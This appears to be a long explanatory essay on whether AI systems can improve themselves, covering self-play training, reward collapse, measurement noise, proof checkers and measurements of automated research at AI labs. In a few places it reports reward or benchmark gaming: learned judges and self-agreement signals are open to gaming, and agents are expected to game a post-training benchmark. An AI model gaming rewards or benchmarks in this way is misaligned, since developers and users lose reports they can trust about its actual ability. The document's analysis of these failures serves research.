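The setter's reward is zero for an exercise that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise the reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so an exercise solved once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875.

The researchers applied this to the 7-billion-weight coding version of Qwen2.5. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics, which it had never practised. Overall, it beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. The 3-billion-weight version gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-weight version gained 13.2. The smallest model levelled off on tasks like those it had practised, while the larger two were still improving after 200 steps.

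The "zero" in the name means that people supplied none of the exercises. Python still supplied or checked every answer, and the starting model had already learned to program from human code. Zhao and colleagues also provided one seed program, which returns its input unchanged, but they report that the model could have started without it.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python as well. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each of them ten times. The most common answer becomes the official one. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

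$$r = 1 - 2\,\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers matched.

The two copies produced everything except the starting model and the training software. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 percent to between 49.1 and 49.9 percent, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The 8-billion-weight version rose from 48.6 to 53.7 percent. About two thirds of the larger model's gain appeared even when an untrained Challenger wrote the questions, so most of it came from practice with answers chosen by vote, not from better questions.

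Then the models got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked in the first round, and the 4-billion-weight model peaked after the third. VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of the voted answers, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. The design contributes to this decline because it rewards questions that the Solver answers inconsistently. Votes are least reliable on those questions, and three out of ten can be enough to set the official answer.

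### Checking the questions

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent such collapses by adjusting the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that the choice of training exercises matters more. They trained the model to predict a program's output. In some runs they used Python to reject programs that failed or gave inconsistent outputs, and in others they kept every exercise. They also varied whether Python or a vote among 16 answers marked the solver's work. They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial programming language where every program has at most one output.

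| Screening | Marking | Accuracy, Python exercises | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| Yes | By running the program | 71% | 61% |
| Yes | By vote | 67% | 60–63% |
| No | By running the program | under 1% | 50–58% |
| No | By vote | under 1% | 18–38% |

With screening, voting worked nearly as well as marking against the true output. The outside check only had to establish that each question had a definite answer, and the model could then mark its own answers by voting.

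Without screening, the vote-trained solver learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost perfectly and almost none were correct. Marking by Python failed because the setter filled the pool with programs whose output depended on chance details of the run, leaving nothing consistent to learn. The artificial language rules out such programs, and there the solver stayed near its starting level. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without screening, but the artificial language result suggests that this holds mainly where ambiguous questions are possible.

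The collapse was also hard to detect early from test scores alone. When the screen let through 5 percent of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training exercises jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but test scores didn't drop until the screen let through a much larger share.

Several systems from 2026 extend self-play to new subjects by finding an outside check for each:

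- *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that work with images. The model describes a scene and writes code that draws it, so the pictures come from running the code.
- *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching, and reports results as good as or better than those of strong systems trained on human examples.
- The system in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) practises turning problems described in words into a form that optimisation software can solve. With 8 billion weights, it outperformed GLM-5, a general-purpose model with 744 billion. A small amount of outside data improved it further.

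*J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a judge to the challenger and the solver. This could extend self-play to subjects where no program can check the answer, but a convincing misconception can again pass as correct.

### Gains that come from chance

Some reported self-improvement may be measurement error. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring an untrained model in the same way as the trained ones. Any change they measured in the untrained model had to be an error.

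The researchers ran Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with the model set to pick the most likely token each time, which should make its answers repeatable. Although the model hadn't changed, it solved six problems only on the second run and nine only on the first, which could be mistaken for learning and forgetting. Much of the difference arose because servers process many requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a similar test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of answers marked right in one run and wrong in the other from 16 to 4.

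Researchers often count a problem as a new ability if the original model failed all of, say, 128 attempts at it and the trained model solved it at least once. By that standard, even the untrained model gained new abilities when it was tried again, solving 7 of the 25 hard competition problems it had previously failed. This can happen by chance. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53 percent chance of failing all 128 attempts. If it does, it still has a 47 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128, with no training.

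Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a stricter one. They pooled 11 separate tests of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and asked whether a trained model's success rate was higher than chance could explain. The untrained model never passed this test by accident. They then compared several ways of training on the same stream of problems:

| Training | Change in accuracy on competition problems (points) | Rarely solved problems that improved, out of 22 |
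|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, chosen by majority vote | +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 in three runs | 0–2 |
| Own solutions, chosen with the answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Solutions from a stronger model | +13.0 to +15.8 in three runs | 8–11 |

The middle row is the most informative because the developers filtered its solutions with an answer key, which is a nearly perfect outside check. They filtered the stronger model's solutions with the same key, so the large difference between those two rows came from which model wrote the solutions. A checker can pick out a good solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and the model produced one at most five times in 1,408 attempts at these 22 problems.

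Of the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the stronger model's solutions helped with five and the majority vote with two, but ten problems are too few to draw a conclusion from. The remaining claim covers only problems that the model could already solve, even if very rarely.

The losses were also real. On a separate set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, selection with the answer key made the model lose 106 that it had been able to solve, and selection by vote made it lose 88. The untrained model typically "lost" 8. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the answer-key run, so that figure alone would have hidden the losses.

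A version that used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning broke down on the competition problems in all three runs, repeating itself endlessly. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 85.1 percent just before the collapse, so the training signal appeared to be improving.

Xu and colleagues trained one model for three short rounds, changing only a small set of LoRA weights, and they don't claim that longer self-training would fail in the same way.

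### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Their result bears on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do anything that the original, or base, model couldn't already do occasionally. Both sides accept that it raises scores when a program can check the answers.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For example, a base model that solves each of 100 problems 5 percent of the time scores 5 percent with one attempt per problem, but over 99 percent with 100 attempts. After training, the model might solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, so it would score 60 percent with either one attempt or 100. It would be far more useful, but it could no longer solve 40 problems that it would almost always have solved within 100 attempts before training.

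*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better than the base model when given one attempt at a problem, but often no better, and sometimes worse, when given many. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen when every attempt at a problem fails.

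*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) collects further evidence that models have much of their reasoning ability before reinforcement learning. Base models already backtrack and check their work, and training may mainly teach them when to do so. In one experiment the paper cites, starting a base model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright", which can't have taught it any mathematics, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

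*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that training on small tasks the model can already solve lets it build long chains of reasoning that the base model never produces. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time completes 30 steps about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises that to 95 percent, the model completes all 30 about 21 percent of the time. It would then be solving a problem that nobody would have seen the base model solve, even though none of the individual steps is new.

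I̵t is partly a dispute about how many attempts to allow.

A self-improving model needs a way to get from the steps it can do to the problems it can't. The paper on curriculum learning argues that rewards can't teach the model anything on those problems until it has some external structure. A person could provide easier versions of a hard problem, and so could a good self-play system. R-Zero's reward favors questions of this middle difficulty, but it measures difficulty by the same vote that becomes unreliable as the questions get harder.

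### When a proof checker does the marking

Mathematics offers a much better check than a vote. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems as exact statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules, so whether a proof is accepted doesn't depend on who wrote it or how convincing it sounds.

In the imperfect-judge example, this cuts the share of wrong answers accepted from 30 percent to zero. Every accepted answer is then right, even if the model succeeds only once in ten thousand attempts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July survey of 1,250 papers, describes LEAP, a system that writes and repairs Lean proofs over many rounds with "essentially no risk" of accepting a false one. It also covers self-play in which a model both proposes conjectures and proves them.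 No person needs to mark these proofs, and the same kind of checker can in principle mark research mathematics.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for instance, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a theorem about fractions can be correct but mean something slightly different from what a mathematician would expect. But reading a statement is usually far less work than checking a long proof. The kernel also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving.

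Most work has no such check. Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, which is how 19 regressions got through in the Bun port. Chen and colleagues list creative writing, dialogue and research taste, including the choice of research directions, as areas with no checkable signal. Models can judge each other's work in these areas, but none of the methods in the survey is nearly as reliable as running a program.

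### Ranking the checks

Chen and colleagues arrange the available signals in order of reliability:

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | Apply only to exact statements |
| Running the work | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Passing doesn't guarantee correctness |
| Learned judges | Reward models, language models as graders | No better than the judge, and open to gaming |
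| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement among answers | The easiest to game |

The survey argues that systems have improved themselves most where the signal was strongest. It describes this as a pattern noticed across the papers, "not a measured law", and some results don't fit it neatly. In the R-Zero experiments, the 4-billion-weight model scored 49.9 percent on mathematics with voted answers and 46.4 percent with Absolute Zero's Python checks. Absolute Zero practises on code, which may explain the difference. The survey also reports that one model training on code improved and then collapsed within a single run, even though its reward came from a genuine check.

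A good signal therefore doesn't make training stable by itself, and it can't supply solutions the model never finds, as the experiment with the answer key showed. The ranking does reflect how long a developer can keep selecting before errors in the check start to dominate, which was about two rounds in the earlier numerical example.

Some researchers hope to move a model's own judgement up the ranking by training the judge as well. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

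No one knows how little outside checking would be enough to keep models improving. In one experiment the survey describes, models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent. A single outside check in the third round made it rise again. That is encouraging, but the experiment measured how much the text changed, not whether it improved.

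## Do the constraints still bind when AI systems build their successors?

A model that helps build its successor gets outside input from researchers, compilers and the results of experiments it can run on chips. Frozen weights matter much less in this setting. The tighter limits are the supply of chips, data and human attention.

### How a lesson reaches the next model

Suppose an engineer asks a model to speed up a training program. The model rewrites part of the program, times it on a small network and confirms that the network still learns as well as before. The engineer approves the change, and the company uses it in its next large training run. The model's own weights haven't changed, but its successor costs less to train, or gets more training for the same money.

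Models can also write practice problems with tests, or run the small experiments used to decide how to set up a large training run. The problems provide new data, which change the direction of the training steps, and an experiment might lead to a better step size. Finite context is also less of an obstacle, because a training run uses far more text than fits in any context window.

Freezing the weights therefore delays improvement but does not cap it. If a company starts a training run every six months, a lesson is delayed by three months on average until the next run starts, and then by the length of that run.

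Shorter intervals between releases could speed up progress considerably if each release still brought the same improvement. Suppose each new model is 10 percent better than the last by some measure, however long it took to develop. Two releases a year give a gain of 21 percent (1.1² = 1.21), while a release every two months gives 77 percent (1.1⁶ = 1.77). But if the gain depends on how much research the company has done since the last release, each two-month release adds only about 3.2 percent, and the yearly gain is still 21 percent.

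The calculation also assumes that 10 percent gains never get harder to find. Steady 10 percent gains would compound, but they would not be recursive by Sunehag's criterion, which requires each model to make the next gain larger or achievable with fewer resources.

### How much of the research do models do?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not people. Company leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

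The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, points out that if the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the output of code only up to a limit. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instantaneous coding would let them finish only twice as many projects, using twice as much code. So an eightfold rise suggests that the other work has sped up too, or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

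In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

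In September 2026, Anthropic published a different measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the amount of automation from 0 to 5.

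Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading is level 4, meaning the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. Over 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none reached level 5, where people have no part. An obvious weakness is that Claude did the grading. A task's description may also make it look more automated than it was, for instance by leaving out the week a researcher spent deciding it was worth doing.

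Even at face value, 26 percent is compatible with a modest overall speed-up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up part of a job:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and $s$ is how many times faster that part has become. If the work Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the time and now takes none, and nothing else changes, the whole job goes 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come partly from speeding up the work that people and Claude do together.

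### Has progress become faster?

METR spent several months inside Anthropic to estimate the actual speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

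METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that guess to estimate the AI-driven part at 1.7 times the normal pace. As a result, these forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts earlier. They all came to expect that by the end of 2027 a company would rather lose its human researchers than its automated ones, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

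Outsiders can check only part of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for progress to double, because chips and waiting time don't speed up along with people. Anthropic had suggested that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, a 1.7-fold pace of progress needs labour to be 3.4 times as fast using Redwood's figure and about 17 times as fast using Anthropic's.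 The staff estimate of four fits the Redwood result much better. The comparison is rough, since the survey and METR's estimate are seven months apart and AI could help in ways other than saving labour.

Faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI is causing it. The research group Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Models wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code then. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so people had nearly doubled the pace with a new training method. METR's case for a different cause this time therefore depends heavily on evidence that the public can't see.

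### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measurement concerns public models. A time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task that a model should complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. Length means the time a human expert takes, however long the model runs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how an earlier version worked. METR timed people on a set of tasks, ran each model about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time, $h$ the horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

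$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take about 7 hours and 20 percent of tasks that take 108 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reached a time horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. The paper estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually did at least as well as the skilled people METR had tested.

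Doubling an AI's time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Anthropic describes a jump in the horizon from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later. Nearly two thirds of the doublings in that jump fall below 30 minutes, so it was less impressive than it looked. The more recent growth is all above 30 minutes, where Fithian finds that difficulty rises fairly steadily, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

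The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines how uncertainty in the human times affects both. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

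Models did much worse on the tasks in METR's new tests that had no clear right answer. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of AI research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

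Hong (2026) reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch AI tested six models on office tasks that its own employees do. None of the models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Agents that train other models

Some experiments test how well one model can improve the training of another, which is the step that matters most for a lineage. With each release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

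The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run is unlikely to become 52 times as fast. The task also suits a frozen model well because Claude can time each version of the program within one session.

In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a problem in AI safety, which was how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

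$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{score with weak supervision} - \text{score of the weak model}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{score of the weak model}}$$

In a week, two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's score and the score from training on correct answers. The agents recovered 97 percent. If those two scores were 60 and 80, the humans' method would score about 64.6 and the agents' 79.4.

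The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other. They worked for a combined 800 hours, about as long as two people work in ten weeks, and used $18,000 worth of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is a serious weakness, because a method has to work at that size to help build a successor.

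Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in their own Claude Code sessions from early 2026 when a person had taken an unproductive detour. They showed various models the work up to each point and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended then compared the model's suggestion with what the person did. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

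These were moments when the person had gone wrong. In another 127 cases, where the person's next move had been good, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 percent of the time. Assuming both figures are typical, Mythos Preview would outperform the people overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were mistakes. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, because it compares models on the same moments.

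### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to AI development, but he doesn't expect runaway self-improvement. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that recursive self-improvement needs a loop that models can close without help, that amplifies itself, and that keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine each condition, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

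He thinks much of the friction comes from how narrow automated research is. Agents are good at improving a single number, but a leading model has to do well at thousands of things at once. He says over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at anything else. So he expects PostTrainBench, which he considers the closest existing benchmark for this work, to become misleading quickly as agents learn to score well on it. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that was supposed to design neural networks automatically, but AutoML never changed his job.

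Lambert argues that adding more agents doesn't solve this. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, and a few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas, and people still decide which projects get the chips.

The evidence since then is mixed. Lambert thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, yet about that many OpenAI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. But mathematics is a favourable case because a proof can be checked piece by piece. The evaluations that METR's staff found useless are what he would have predicted about research taste.

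Whether progress is "linear" depends partly on the scale. A horizon that grows tenfold each year is exponential in hours but a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If Lambert means that the line on the logarithmic chart won't bend upwards, METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled is evidence against his view. But he did expect 2026 to be a huge step, and he warns that the start of an S-shaped curve always feels exponential, so one fast year can't settle whether he is right.

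Anthropic answers the argument about taste by arguing that ideas as important as the transformer come along years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Human judgement can therefore be a bottleneck and still allow a very large speedup. If choosing a direction is only 5 percent of the work, then by Amdahl's law, making the other 95 percent ten times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of 6.9, and making it instantaneous speeds it up by a factor of 20.

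The 5 percent may grow, however, because when agents produce ten times as many results, somebody has to read them and decide which to believe. Anthropic already finds that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

### Data that nobody has collected

In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, makes a separate argument about what the models learn from. He argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience and mostly don't write down, such as running a huge cluster of chips or making the chips. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough material, the first attempt to train on it would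 fail, and such delays would add years to the process.

Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training exercises for AI companies, says the supply of human experts limits this work. For exercises about attacks on AI systems, for example, the number of first-rate attackers to hire is limited, and he says anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, replies that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's cars needed. He concludes that it must be possible to learn from much less data, and that automated researchers could look for the method. In his view, a good enough method would carry over from one field to another, with a small amount of real-world data to confirm that it works. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at finding such new approaches.

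Progress so far looks more like what Reed and McIntyre describe. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. That pattern would fit the ranking of verifiers in the previous section.

The argument is weaker for AI research than for chipmaking or law. Much of the missing information is about which training methods work, and a lab produces it by running experiments. A lab whose staff work through an AI system all day also records many of their decisions and their outcomes. Anthropic found its 129 detours in this kind of record. Recordings of experts at work may be too unstructured to train on directly, as McIntyre says of most fields, but the lab can collect them without filming anyone.

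### Could software gains alone be enough?

Experiments need chips even when data is plentiful. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems took over all the research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, and these would improve the software further. But the easy improvements come first, so later ones would be harder to find.

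A simple model shows what decides the outcome. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the software and $R$ the amount of research effort:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R\,A^{-1/r}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $r$ is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI systems do the research on a fixed set of chips, $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to $A^{1-1/r}$. The process therefore accelerates only if $r$ is greater than 1. If $r = 2$, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. If $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time, and if $r = 0.5$, each takes twice as long as the last.

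Forethought estimates $r$ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. One analysis found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14). Another found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months. Forethought estimates a halving time of about 6 months for both training and running, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research workforce has grown, which would put $r$ above 1.

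That conclusion assumes that research effort produced all of the improvement. Over the same years, AI companies bought far more chips, which let them run more and larger experiments. If some of the improvement came from the extra experiments, research effort alone would have achieved less, and the true $r$ for a fixed set of chips would be lower, possibly below 1.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This holds for small experiments, but some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, as the Claude agents' method did. The only sure way to find out whether a method works on a large model is to train one.

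Training time is another obstacle. If every run takes three months, there can be only four successive generations a year, however many researchers are available. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, the gains compound to 46 percent a year. A company could use a doubling of training efficiency to finish the same run in half the time or to train a better model in the original three months, but not both.

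METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic in October 2026, which is some evidence for Forethought's position. But that observation didn't test the software-only argument, because people still did much of the research and the company's supply of chips wasn't fixed.

### Bottlenecks that any laboratory would have

Only some of these obstacles have anything to do with language models:

| Bottleneck | Where it comes from |
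|---|---|
| Delay before a lesson reaches the weights | How companies train and release models |
| Many examples needed for each skill | Present learning methods |
| Agents that all have the same ideas | Running copies of one model |
| Poor judgement about what to study | Unknown |
| People who must review and approve the work | The organisation, and caution |
| Too few chips for large experiments | Any research on large networks |
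| Experiments that take a long time | Any research programme |

The need for many examples is the limit in this list that is most clearly a weakness of current models, since people learn from far fewer. A company can reduce the problem of models producing similar ideas by mixing models from different families, as with the voters in the section on context. Even a lab staffed entirely by brilliant people would have to wait for chips. Both that lab and a model that could update its weights every second would have to wait 60 years to learn whether a drug taken at 30 prolongs life.

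Judgement is the hardest ability to trace to a particular constraint. Anthropic says it is unclear whether current training methods and architectures can produce it. One of the company's employees thinks people are still better at seeing the bigger picture beyond the immediate task. Finite context could be the reason, if an agent can't fit years of a laboratory's history into its context at once. Slow feedback could also be the reason, because a choice of research direction may take a year to prove right or wrong, and a company can't give a model many thousands of practice attempts at that pace. In that case human scientists have the same problem, and they also develop good judgement slowly.
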